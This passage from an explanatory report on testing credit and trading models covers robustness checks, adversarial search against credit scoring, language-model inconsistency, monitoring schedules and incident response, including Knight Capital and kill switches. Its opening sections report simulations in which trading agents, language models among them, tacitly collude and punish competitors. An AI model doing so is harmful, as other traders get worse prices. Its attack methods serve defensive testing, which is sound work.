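Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, applied the same approach to a simulated securities market. In the main version, two agents knew the true value of an asset and traded it alongside others who traded at random. The more aggressively an agent traded, the further the price moved towards the true value, which left less profit for both. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment and measured collusion on a scale from 0, for full competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel. When there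 was little random trading, the average score was about 0.75, though the agents' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level.

The agents sustained these profits in two ways. In quiet markets, they held back until the price moved too sharply, then all traded aggressively for a couple of rounds, which punished whoever had caused the move. When the researchers stopped the agents from seeing the previous price, the collusion disappeared. In noisy markets, the profits came from a learning error rather than from punishment. If an aggressive trade was unlucky and lost heavily, the agent gave that kind of trade a low value and rarely tried it again. The lender made the same mistake with the delivery drivers. Because all the agents became too cautious, they all earned more, while the market became less liquid and its prices less accurate.

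The relevance of these results to real markets is disputed, partly because the agents learn so slowly. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that their agents typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and Dou and colleagues report between about 20 million and 50 billion. At one round a second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of ordinary trading days. At a thousand rounds a second, 20 million would take less than one day, but 50 billion would take more than eight years.

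Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train such software in simulated markets before using it in live ones, which removes much of the waiting. But agents that firms train separately may not cooperate when they meet. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) tested pretrained agents in pricing games with limited time to adapt. Q-learning agents colluded less when the games were shorter, and much less when the firms had different costs. But when the costs were equal, each type of algorithm they tested, including language models, could still reach a collusive outcome in which no agent gained by changing its strategy.

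Other simulations have produced less worrying results. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion* (2025), an adaptive agent won a dominant share of the market by adjusting its price quotes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a different possibility, that agents trained on similar data or running the same underlying model share errors. Firms that buy trading agents from the same supplier therefore have more reason for concern than firms that build their own.

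Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the agents had no agreement and no intent. This matters legally because, as Dou and colleagues point out, competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent. But it doesn't answer their economic argument, because other traders get worse prices whether or not anybody intended it. The simulations show that the behaviour is possible under particular conditions, not that trading firms' agents are already doing it. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators have expressed interest in the research.

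Before a firm lets an agent trade, it can test for this behaviour by running several copies in a simulated market, forcing one to trade aggressively for a single round and checking whether the others retaliate. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), which studies agents that split large orders into smaller trades, describes such forced deviations as a natural way to study what sustains collusion. However, the agents in Dou and colleagues' noisy markets did not retaliate, so they would have passed this test. The firm should therefore also compare the agents' profits with what they would earn under full competition, which it can calculate in a simulated market but usually not in a real one.

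## How should robustness be tested after launch?

Most robustness tests don't need outcomes, so the lender can find out in minutes whether its model would decline someone for earning $100 more.

### Why a launch test expires

Suppose the lender's credit model passed every test in January. Those results don't cover what has changed by June: the lender has retrained the model and taken on a new sales partner, forgers have found a payslip template that gets through, and the supplier of the language model that reads payslips has replaced it with a newer version under the same name.

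The lender needs to test at regular intervals as well as after changes it knows about. It can retest when it retrains a model or signs up a sales partner, but it may never hear about the forgers' template or the supplier's new version. Some suppliers let customers stay on a specific version of a language model, but they eventually withdraw old versions, and they can change the filters or hardware around a version without changing its name.

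### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change under at least one permitted change to the input. To measure it, the lender takes 1,000 recent applications, alters each in every way a written list permits, and counts how many get a different decision at least once.

The result depends almost entirely on the list of permitted changes. If the list allows income to change by only 1%, perhaps 6 of the 1,000 decisions flip. If it allows 10%, perhaps 70 do. If it allows any income, nearly every approval flips, because the lender would decline almost anybody who earned nothing. Those flips are not a concern, because decisions should change when the facts change.

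In published tests, the measured drop in performance depends on how much the attack can change each input and which inputs it can change. Baviskar attacked a credit model whose AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks borrowers by risk, was 0.735 before the attack. When the attack could move each input by 0.01 on a standardised scale, AUROC fell to about 0.71. At 0.05 it was 0.66, and at 0.10 about 0.56, close to guessing. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, kept the size of the change constant and varied which fields the attack could alter. With every field open, AUROC fell from about 0.90 to between 0.74 and 0.78. When they allowed changes only to fields an applicant could plausibly influence, such as income, card balances and the purpose of the loan, AUROC stayed above 0.85.

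A list that permits impossible applications can give misleading results. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied an attack designed for images to a table of records and got invalid values in a field that should hold one of a few categories. A version of the attack with suitable constraints avoided this and took little extra time. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that, among models with ordinary training, resistance to unconstrained attacks was unrelated to resistance to attacks that had to produce plausible records, so a firm that chose its model by the unconstrained test could easily choose the wrong one.

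The lender should also record how far each score moves. If permitted alterations can shift a score by at most one percentage point, only applicants between 9% and 11% can flip, and the lender expects much the same from applicants at 9.9% and 10.1%. But if a misplaced comma moves an applicant from 4% to 14%, that reveals a fault. A low flip rate also does not prove that decisions are good, since a model that approves everybody has a flip rate of zero.

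### Missing and noisy fields

Sudjianto and Zhang recommend adding small errors to inputs such as income and checking that approvals don't change dramatically. The lender could multiply each income by a random number between 0.97 and 1.03, to imitate the rounding it sees on honest applications. They also suggest altering details that should make no difference, such as formatting. An income of "$3,200" and one of "3200.00" should lead to the same decision.

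Next, the lender blanks one field at a time. Suppose the software treats an applicant as having no missed payments whenever the credit bureau fails to reply. When the lender removes the bureau's data from the 1,000 test applications, approvals rise from 600 to 720. An outage at the bureau would therefore lead the lender to approve more applicants. To prevent this, the lender can change the software to wait for the data or send the case to a person.

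Errors in the data can also make a model too strict. Niewzwaag and colleagues replaced some values with the lowest or highest in the data, at a corruption rate of 10%. The models ranked borrowers less accurately, with AUROC falling to about 0.86, and predicted 8% more defaults. At a lender, many of those extra predicted defaulters would be good applicants whose data was recorded wrongly.

### Rules that must hold

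Some rules should hold for every applicant. For example, a higher income, all else equal, should not make a credit score worse. The lender can test this by raising each applicant's income in 20 steps of $100 and checking whether the estimated chance of default ever goes up. Suppose the model estimates a 6% chance of default for an applicant at $3,200 and 7% at $3,300, because the training data contained a few people around $3,300 who defaulted. At least one of those estimates must be wrong, and the lender can tell without knowing whether the applicant would repay.

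Keeping "all else equal" means keeping her debt payments at $800, so when her income rises to $3,300, her debt ratio has to fall from 0.25 to 0.24. A test that left the ratio at 0.25 would combine figures that no applicant could have.

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost can enforce such a rule during training, so that no increase in the chosen input raises the estimated risk. The lender should still run the test through its whole system, because the software around the model can break the rule. Another useful rule is that $3,200 a month and $38,400 a year must produce the same decision. Testing that rule after every software release would have caught the wrong unit described in the first section before it affected anybody.

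Plausible rules can be wrong, so someone who understands the business has to approve the list of rules. For example, a fraud model may reasonably give a higher fraud score to a shop assistant who claims to earn $9,000 a month than to one who claims to earn $2,300.

### Economic stress

A stress test estimates how the lender's decisions would turn out in bad conditions. Suppose the lender earns $400 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default. If a recession made every borrower 1.5 times as likely to default as the model estimates, the monthly profit on 6,000 loans would fall from $1.38 million to $870,000.

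The total is still positive, but the riskiest loans now lose money. A loan breaks even at a default risk of 400 / 3,400, or 11.8%. An applicant with a score of 9% has an actual risk of 13.5%, so approving her costs the lender money on average. To avoid such loans, the lender would have to lower its cut-off from 10% to about 7.8%, a figure it can agree on before a recession. It can also work backwards to find that defaults would have to reach about 2.35 times their normal level before the month's lending lost money overall.

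All of this depends on the assumed multiplier. Defaults might double among builders and hardly change among nurses, so the lender should try several scenarios, including ones that affect only one region or trade.

Stress might also make a model easier to manipulate. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, tested this on LendingClub loans from 2014 and 2015. The study sorted the loans by the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect American shares to be, and trained one tree-based model on 166,027 loans from calm periods and another on 100,976 from volatile ones. It then attacked 2,000 test loans from each group, changing each input by at most 0.1. AUROC fell from 1.0000 in both groups to 0.9554 in the calm group and 0.9123 in the volatile one, so the fall was almost twice as large under stress.

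That result is weak evidence. A perfect AUROC of 1.0000 is not believable for predicting defaults. The best models in *TabularBench* reached about 0.72 on LendingClub data, and Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the data leak the outcome into the inputs. Baviskar attributes the perfect score to how easily the sampled features separate the two groups, but a leak is more likely. Other measures in the same study suggest the opposite result. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points in the calm group and 38 in the volatile one, and the estimated loss per loan rose by 213% and 198%. The United States also had no recession in 2014 or 2015. Default rates in the two groups were 17.4% and 18.2%, so the "stress" was mostly in the stock market.

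### What a clean result proves

If the lender runs 3,000 random tests and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This limit comes from the same calculation used for 20,000 test cases in the first section, and is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. With 10,000 applications a month, a rate just under 0.1% could still mean nearly 10 monthly failures.

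The figure applies only to inputs like the ones in the sample. If 1% of the tests involve farmers, the lender has tested 30 farmers, and finding no failures among them only rules out a failure rate above about 10% for farmers. The tests must also be independent. If the lender makes 100 variations of each of 30 applications, it has run 3,000 tests but learned about only 30 people.

Random tests are weak evidence of how a model handles inputs that an attacker chooses. Suppose one in 10,000 alterations would turn a particular refusal into an approval. A test of 3,000 random alterations would have a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker with a good imitation of the model can try a million alterations on it overnight and submit only one that works.

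### Searching for the worst alteration

In an adversarial search, testers look for that alteration on purpose. With a neural network, they can calculate whether raising or lowering each input would improve the score. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every permitted input once in the direction that improves the score. Projected gradient descent is stronger. It takes many small steps, recalculates the direction each time, and pulls back any input that has passed its limit. The score of a tree-based model changes in jumps, so testers usually try many combinations of changes, keep the most promising, and vary those again.

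The lender could start with 500 declined applications and allow three changes: raising stated income by up to 10%, which is within its payroll check's tolerance; adding one month in the job; and switching to any other loan purpose. Suppose choosing among these changes at random flips 10 decisions, but the search finds changes that flip 60, for a flip rate of 12%. If 45 of the 60 involve going from 23 months in a job to 24, the lender can remove most of the problem by smoothing the model's jump at 24 months.

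Baviskar's study of a credit model under attack used a small neural network and limited changes to the inputs to 0.05. AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.658, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 74.3%, and the expected loss on the portfolio rose by about 5%. The paper doesn't name its dataset, so readers can't check whether the altered applications were plausible, and its limits treat each input separately. The attack pushed the model towards the wrong answer for every applicant, so it also made good borrowers look risky. No applicant would edit a payslip to look riskier, so the drop in performance probably overstates what dishonest applicants could achieve with changes of that size.

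*TabularBench* used a stronger and more careful attack that combined gradients with a search and counted an altered application only if its fields were consistent with each other. The data covered 1.2 million LendingClub loans, 20% of which went bad. The attack could change an application by a total distance of up to 0.5 across all its fields. The table shows the percentage of bad loans that each of five kinds of neural network identified.

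| Model | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the five models performed almost equally well on honest applications. Under attack, one still caught more than half of the bad loans, while the other four caught almost none. A bank that compared them only on past loans could not have seen this difference.

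The benchmark has limits. Simonetto and colleagues didn't attack XGBoost, although it ranked the LendingClub loans slightly better than any of the five networks and lenders are more likely to use it. They held fixed the fields that LendingClub controls, but may have let the attack change facts that come from a credit bureau. A distance of 0.5 is also hard to translate into dollars or months, so it is unclear how many of the altered applications would have passed a check with an employer.

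### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training adds applications altered by an attack to the training data, labelled with their true outcomes. In the table, it made TabTransformer and RLN much more resistant, did little for VIME, and ruined STG and TabNet. A firm therefore has to retest a model after adversarial training, on both unaltered and altered applications.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary data even when it succeeds. TabTransformer caught more bad loans after the training partly because it flagged more borrowers. Its overall accuracy on ordinary data fell from 63.3% to 59.0%, which implies that the share of good borrowers it wrongly flagged rose from about 38% to 45%. RLN's accuracy fell much less, from 64.1% to 62.8%.

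Niewzwaag and colleagues report a smaller drop in performance. They trained three kinds of model on 396,030 LendingClub loans, with attacked examples making up a fifth of the training data. On honest applications, AUROC never fell by more than about 0.007, but the share of defaulters that the models caught could change far more. For a neural network trained against the fast gradient attack, that share fell from 77.3% to 68.4%, while the share of good borrowers it correctly passed rose from 82.5% to 88.8%. The model still ranked people almost as well but had become more lenient, so a lender could undo much of the change by moving its cut-off. However, a dashboard that showed only AUROC or overall accuracy would hide the change from the lender.

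The reported gains under attack look too good. Models with ordinary training had an AUROC of about 0.87 against gradient attacks with a limit of 0.1, while models trained on those attacks reached between 0.95 and 0.98, higher than their 0.90 on honest data. Results for good borrowers were identical with and without the attack, so the attack evidently changed only the files of people who would default. A model could therefore identify defaulters by detecting the alteration. In real life, some people who exaggerate their income go on to repay. The AUROC of 0.90 on honest data is also far above the 0.72 in *TabularBench*, which again raises the suspicion of leaked outcomes.

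The more reliable finding is that protection didn't carry over between kinds of damage. Training on gradient attacks gave almost no protection against random corruption, and training on random corruption gave almost none against the fast or repeated gradient attacks. Training on a mixture of all four kinds gave the most balanced results. A good score on one attack is therefore a poor reason for the lender to skip testing the others.

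Baviskar reports that adversarial training made predicted probabilities match actual default rates only slightly less closely. It also raised AUROC slightly, from 0.735 to 0.743 on honest data and from 0.658 to 0.666 under attack. But the attack still lowered AUROC by about 0.077, as it had before, so the training did not make the model's ranking any harder to disrupt. The predicted probabilities under attack did become more accurate.

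Because the benefits are so uneven, the lender should first fix the jumps its search finds and use its own verified income figures. If a search still flips many decisions after that, the lender can consider adversarial training.

### Guarantees for tree-based models

A search that finds no alteration that changes a model's decision may have missed one. For models built from decision trees, a firm can sometimes prove that no permitted alteration changes a decision, because each tree has a limited number of possible outputs.

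Suppose a simplified model starts at 5% and adds the results of three trees. An applicant earns $3,200, has debt payments of $800 and has been in her job for 23 months. The lender permits her income to vary by 5%, from $3,040 to $3,360, and her time in the job by one month:

- One tree subtracts 1 point if income is above $3,000. Every permitted income is, so this tree always gives −1.
- Another adds 3 points below 24 months in a job and 1 point from 24 months on. Both results are possible, so the worst is +3.
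- The last adds 2 points if the debt ratio is above 0.26 and 1 point otherwise. At $3,040 the ratio is 0.263, so the worst is +2.

The worst possible total is 5 − 1 + 3 + 2 = 9%, which is below the 10% cut-off. This proves that the lender would approve her at every permitted income and length of employment, including values it never tried. Real models add up their trees' outputs on a different scale, but the reasoning is the same.

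If the worst total had come to 11%, the lender would not have proved the opposite, because one tree's worst result might require an income below $3,100 and another's an income above $3,200, and no applicant can have both. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) shows that general-purpose optimisation software can settle such cases exactly, but that it can be very slow for large models. A practical compromise is to use the quick sum for every applicant and the exact method only for those the sum leaves in doubt.

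A robustness proof covers only the model and the alterations on the list. It doesn't rule out a wrong unit in the software that feeds the model, or show that approving the applicant is a good idea.

### Running a language model twice on the same file

A credit model always gives the same score for the same inputs, but a language model may give different answers. Suppose the lender uses a language model to read bank statements and decide whether an applicant's income is regular. The lender runs 200 files through it five times each, and the answer varies for 12 of them, or 6%. At that rate, the answer would depend partly on chance for about 600 of the month's 10,000 applicants.

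Five runs miss some unstable files. If the model calls a particular income regular 80% of the time, all five runs will agree with probability 0.8^5 + 0.2^5, or 33%. Ten runs would cut that probability to 11% but cost twice as much.

Setting a model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the likeliest next word, reduces variation in its output but may not remove it. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured consistency on financial tasks in 480 runs of five models, with 16 runs for each condition. At temperature zero, two small models were 100% consistent, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was 12.5% consistent. With a little randomness switched on, database queries stayed stable, but answers to questions from retrieved documents did not.

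With 16 runs per condition, the margin of error on the 12.5% figure runs from 3.5% to 36%, and even a model that gave perfectly consistent results could still have a true inconsistency rate of 17%. Both researchers worked for IBM, and one of the two perfectly consistent models was IBM's own. The study tested only one very large model, so it doesn't establish that large models are less consistent in general.

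Newer models still vary on harder tasks. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents simulated data and asked them whether returns were predictable. On 20 datasets with no real pattern, three runs of the same model reached the same conclusion on 70% to 85% of the datasets for three of the models, and on 45% for Qwen3-32B. When the data contained a faint real pattern, Qwen3-32B's runs agreed on only 15% of the datasets. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found considerable variation across 480 data analyses by six models, even under identical settings, and recommend running every analysis several times.

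Firms that run a model on their own computers can get much more consistent replies to identical prompts. The trading agents in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) ran locally at temperature zero, with software that kept each reply independent of other requests processed at the same time. Identical prompts got identical replies in more than 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart.

A model's average score can stay nearly the same between runs even when its answers on individual files change. In *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, the scores of three models on question answering and reasoning varied by less than one percentage point across three runs. But a model that gets 90% of files right in each run could get a different 10% wrong each time, so two runs could disagree on up to 20% of the files. The lender therefore needs to compare answers from repeated runs file by file. It also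 needs to check them against the correct answers, because a consistent model can make the same mistake every time.

### A schedule for the lender

The schedule below combines regular tests with tests that follow an event. The limits are illustrative, and the lender would adjust them after seeing its first results.

| When | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 200 invented files through the whole system | Any changed credit score, or more than 10 changed answers from the language model |
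| Before a retrained model or new software goes live | Rules, units and 3% noise in income | Any broken rule, or a flip rate above 3% |
| Every month | Blank fields, unusual applicants, and five runs of the language model on each of 200 files | Any approval without bureau data, or fewer than 95% of files with five matching answers |
| Every quarter | Adversarial search on 500 declined applications | Flip rate above 5% |
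| Every year | Recession scenarios, double the usual volume, and a full test of the fallback | Any scenario without an agreed cut-off, or any skipped check |
| When a supplier changes its model, announced or not | All the daily and monthly tests | Same limits as above |
| When a new sales partner or data source starts | Noise, blank fields and rules on its first 300 applications | Same limits as above |
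| When the fraud team finds a new trick | Adversarial search with that trick on the list | Flip rate above 5% |
| When unemployment rises by one percentage point | Recession scenarios with current figures | Any scenario in which the current cut-off loses money |

The lender runs a daily test to detect model changes that its supplier hasn't announced. It sends the 200 invented files through the same connection as real applications and compares the results with the saved answers. The credit model should reproduce its scores exactly, so even one difference means something has changed.

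The test should allow for some variation in the language model's answers. If they normally differ from the saved ones on 2% of the files, or four a day, with a standard deviation of about 2, a limit of 10 differences would rarely raise a false alarm. If a new version changed 8% of the answers, the lender would expect 16 differences and have a better than 90% chance of noticing on the first day. A version that changed only the answers for farmers might go unnoticed, so the set should contain a larger share of farmers and other unusual cases than the lender's ordinary applicants do.

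With one test a day, a new version could still handle up to 333 applications before the next test. If that is too many, the lender can run the files every hour. It can also require the supplier by contract to give notice of changes, so that the lender has time to run the new version in shadow before relying on it.

No study shows that this timetable is better than another. The lender can adjust it based on the results. If four quarterly searches in a row flip fewer than 1% of decisions and the model hasn't changed, the lender could search twice a year and use the time saved to test the language model.

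### How trading algorithms are tested

The law already requires trading firms to review their systems regularly. An EU regulation that has applied since January 2018 requires firms that trade by algorithm to test each algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and to review and validate their trading systems every year. The yearly review includes stress tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The risk management function writes a report, internal auditors check it, and senior managers approve it. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to review their trading controls at least once a year and their chief executives to certify those controls.

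The lender could copy several of these features. A fixed multiple such as "twice the busiest level" makes it hard to choose an easy test. If the lender sent 667 applications a day through a copy of its system instead of 333, it might find that the bureau's replies arrive too late and the software goes ahead without them. Approval by senior managers also means nobody can quietly ignore a bad result.

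The trading rules, though, exist mainly to keep markets orderly. Their stress tests therefore measure whether a system can cope with heavy traffic, and an algorithm could pass while making poor decisions for its clients. The rules don't require anything like a flip rate. A yearly review is also too slow for a model that retrains every night, and firms have to judge for themselves which updates are substantial.

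The EU regulation requires firms to check again that their algorithms work properly with an exchange's systems when the exchange materially changes those systems, because an outside change can invalidate a test. Exchanges normally announce such changes in advance and provide a place to test. A lender that depends on someone else's language model may get neither, so it needs its own daily files.

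## What should a firm do when a check fails?

A firm should limit the damage before it looks for the cause, because a faulty system keeps making decisions while engineers study it. The firm then has to diagnose and repair the fault, correct the bad decisions already made, and show that the system is safe to restart.

Suppose that on a Monday the lender releases new software for reading payslips. The software reads only the first payslip in each application, so people with two jobs appear to earn less than they do. About 25 of the 333 daily applicants have two jobs. The lender normally approves 15 of them but now approves only five, so it wrongly declines 10 people a day, or 3% of all applicants. On Wednesday evening, a check by customer group shows that the lender has approved 15 of the 75 applicants with two jobs since Monday, instead of the expected 45 or so.

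### Deciding how urgent an alarm is

That gap is about seven standard deviations, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The dashboard could still be wrong, so someone should check ten of the declined applications, which takes a few minutes.

How quickly a lender must respond depends on how fast the harm grows and whether the lender can undo it. The lender has 30 days to answer a complete application, so it can hold back refusal letters to people with two jobs while staff investigate. But the mistyped cut-off in the first section adds about $28,000 of loans an hour, and the money leaves the same day, so the lender should stop paying out loans at once and investigate afterwards.

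Staff under pressure tend to wait for one more piece of evidence. The lender can guard against this by setting a deadline in advance. If after 30 minutes the person on duty still can't rule out serious harm, they contain the fault and carry on investigating.

### What a fast response saves

At 10 wrong refusals a day, the lender has about 30 cases to find and correct if it detects the fault after three days, and about 300 if it takes 30 days. If each case takes half an hour to review, the reviews take about 15 hours in total after three days and 150 after 30, plus a phone call to resolve each case.

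Compensation also grows. If 40% of these people have since borrowed $5,000 elsewhere for a year, at 24% instead of the lender's 12%, each of those borrowers pays about $343 more in interest. Covering this costs about $4,100 if 12 people borrowed elsewhere and $41,000 if 120 did. The real difference is probably larger, because the share who have borrowed elsewhere rises over time and people become harder to reach.

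A slow check might never find this fault. The overall approval rate falls only from 60% to 57%, which is right at the weekly alarm limit, so the lender would have roughly an even chance of an alarm each week. Default figures would not help, because the lender sees defaults only among applicants it approved (the selective labels problem).

### Ways to contain a fault

| Means | Works best when | Does harm when |
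|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | The system is mostly right and losses grow with the size of each action | The fault is wrongly refusing people, because stricter limits refuse more of them |
| Human review | Few cases are at risk and they can wait | Cases outnumber reviewers, or reviewers defer to the model |
| An earlier version | The latest release caused the fault and the old version still works with everything around it | The fault lies elsewhere, or the old version shares it |
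| A simple fallback model | Decisions can't wait for a person | It reads the same faulty input, or makes more mistakes than the fault does |
| A full stop | Each further action could do large damage that nobody can undo | The system protects people, as a fraud model does |

The lender's best option is a narrow response. If it lowered the cut-off from 10% to 8%, it would decline even more people with two jobs. Going back to last month's credit model would change nothing, because the payslip software would give that model the wrong income too.

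A simple fallback model could cost more than the fault. The 10 wrong refusals cost the lender about $2,300 a day in lost profit. If the fallback approved 55% of applicants and 6% of those approved defaulted, it would earn about $10,000 a day less than the normal system, using the earlier figures of $400 earned on a repaid loan and $3,000 lost on a default. Sending only the 25 applicants with two jobs to an underwriter, at 20 minutes each, would take just over eight hours of staff time a day, compared with 111 hours to review all 333 applications.

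Stopping a fraud model is harder to justify. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent, averaging $150 each. Its model blocks 140 of these, saving $21,000 a day. A fault then raises the number of honest payments it wrongly blocks from 300 to 900 a day. Switching the model off would end the wrong blocks but let another $21,000 of fraud through each day, and more once criminals noticed. If the bank instead raised the score at which the model blocks a payment, it might get back to 300 wrong blocks and still stop half the fraud. The bank also has to decide, before any emergency, whether payments would go through unchecked or not at all during a full stop.

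Stopping a trading system has a similar drawback. Cancelling its orders prevents new trades, but the firm still holds whatever the system has already bought, which may keep losing value. If the system was making trades to offset other risks, stopping it leaves those risks uncovered.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Three well-documented failures show good and bad ways to respond to a fault. Machine learning did not cause any of them, but a firm with a faulty AI model would face the same choices.

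The clearest example of stopping too late is Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code used a setting that had once switched on an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003, but it was still on the missed server. The function had relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete, and Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

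On 1 August 2012, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had warnings. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit and the monitoring screen didn't show it. At the average rate that day, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

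Staff then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which brought back the old function there too and made the losses worse. Going back to an earlier version is often the right response to a bad release, but only after somebody has checked what that version will do in the current system.

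Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC found that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Who may order a stop

The EU regulation on algorithmic trading requires a trading firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to the switch or be able to contact someone who does. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require that the people who oversee a high-risk system, such as a credit model, can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. American law has no comparable general rule about who may stop a consumer lender's model.

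The lender should let anyone on the duty team order a stop without asking permission, and require a more senior person to approve the restart. A mistaken stop does the lender little harm, since an hour's pause delays about 14 applications. At Knight, each minute spent asking a manager for permission could have cost $10 million. For systems that protect people, such as the bank's fraud model, the duty team should switch to an agreed fallback instead of simply turning the model off.

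The kill switch also has to work when the system is malfunctioning. Faulty software may not respond to a stop command, so a better switch withdraws the system's permission to act, for example by closing its connection to the exchange or cancelling an agent's access to the payment service. The lender also has to decide what happens to half-finished work, such as loans it has approved but not yet paid out.

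### How well people catch a model's errors

Firms and regulators turn most readily to human review as a containment measure, but experiments show that people often follow a machine when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

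People also notice less when they expect a machine to alert them. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without one responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

Neither study involved loans, but Green and Chen (2019) tested predictions about loan repayment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. People predicted repayment better with a model's help than without it, but they couldn't judge the model's accuracy well and didn't adjust how much they relied on it to match its accuracy. The participants were online workers, so trained underwriters might do better.

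The best evidence for human review comes from an American child-welfare office whose software had miscalculated some of its risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about each family, which probably helped. A reviewer who sees only the model's score and summary has no independent information to check them against.

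Errors are also easy to miss when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff check luggage. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did.

Reviewing every refusal would therefore be a poor safeguard for the lender. It normally declines 133 people a day and now declines 143, of whom 10 deserve a loan. Reviewing all 143 at 10 minutes each would take about 24 hours of staff time a day. If the reviewers caught six of the 10 mistaken refusals but also reversed 5% of the 133 correct ones, they would approve about seven bad loans a day along with the six good ones.

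Sending only the 25 applicants with two jobs to an underwriter avoids most of these problems. The underwriter should see both payslips and decide before seeing the score, which the software calculated from the wrong income. At 20 minutes a file, one underwriter can barely keep up, so the lender needs a second if the fault lasts more than a few days.

### Finding and repairing the cause

Engineers should look for the cause in a copy of the system, not in the live one as Knight's staff did. At the lender, they could work as follows:

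1. Save the logs and the current version of every component before anyone changes anything.
2. Run the 75 applications through the copy and confirm that it makes the same 15 approvals.
3. Put back the previous version of one component at a time. With the old credit model, nothing changes. With the old payslip software, 30 refusals become approvals.
4. Open those 30 files and look for what they have in common. All of them contain two payslips.

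If engineers had changed the credit model and the payslip software together, the refusals would also have disappeared, but the engineers wouldn't have known which change mattered. They might then have kept an older, less accurate credit model for no reason.

The repair should cover faults of the same kind as well as the one that triggered the alarm. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after an exercise. It changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repeat instead of asking whether any of its systems could send wrong orders. The lender should likewise test its system on applicants with three jobs, a job and a pension, or a payslip that runs to two pages.

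### Records for finding the people affected

To find the 30 people it wrongly declined, the lender needs these records for every decision:

- **Inputs:** the original documents and the figures that the software took from them. If it kept only the figures, it would see one salary and have no sign of the other.
- **Model version:** the version of the credit model and of all the software around it, which shows which decisions came after Monday's release.
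- **Settings:** the cut-off, the units and any limits in force at the time.
- **Score:** the estimated chance of default, which lets staff check that the copy reproduces the original result.
- **Action:** what the lender did and when, including any change a person made.
- **Reason:** the reasons in the refusal letter, which here would wrongly blame the applicant's debts relative to her income.

The lender can use these records to pick out the 60 applicants with two jobs whom it has declined since Monday, rerun their files and find the 30 refusals that change. If it had no such records, it would have to contact everyone it declined during the period, which would be about 430 people after three days and 4,300 after 30 days.

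American lenders generally must keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The AI Act will require firms that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for a lender that waits a year to see who defaults.

Records spread across several systems may be of little use. In an order against the credit bureau Equifax, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) found that staff had to piece together the results of past customer disputes from several places with limited information. It told Equifax to keep a single record of each dispute for three years and to make the records searchable in bulk.

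### Equifax, 2022

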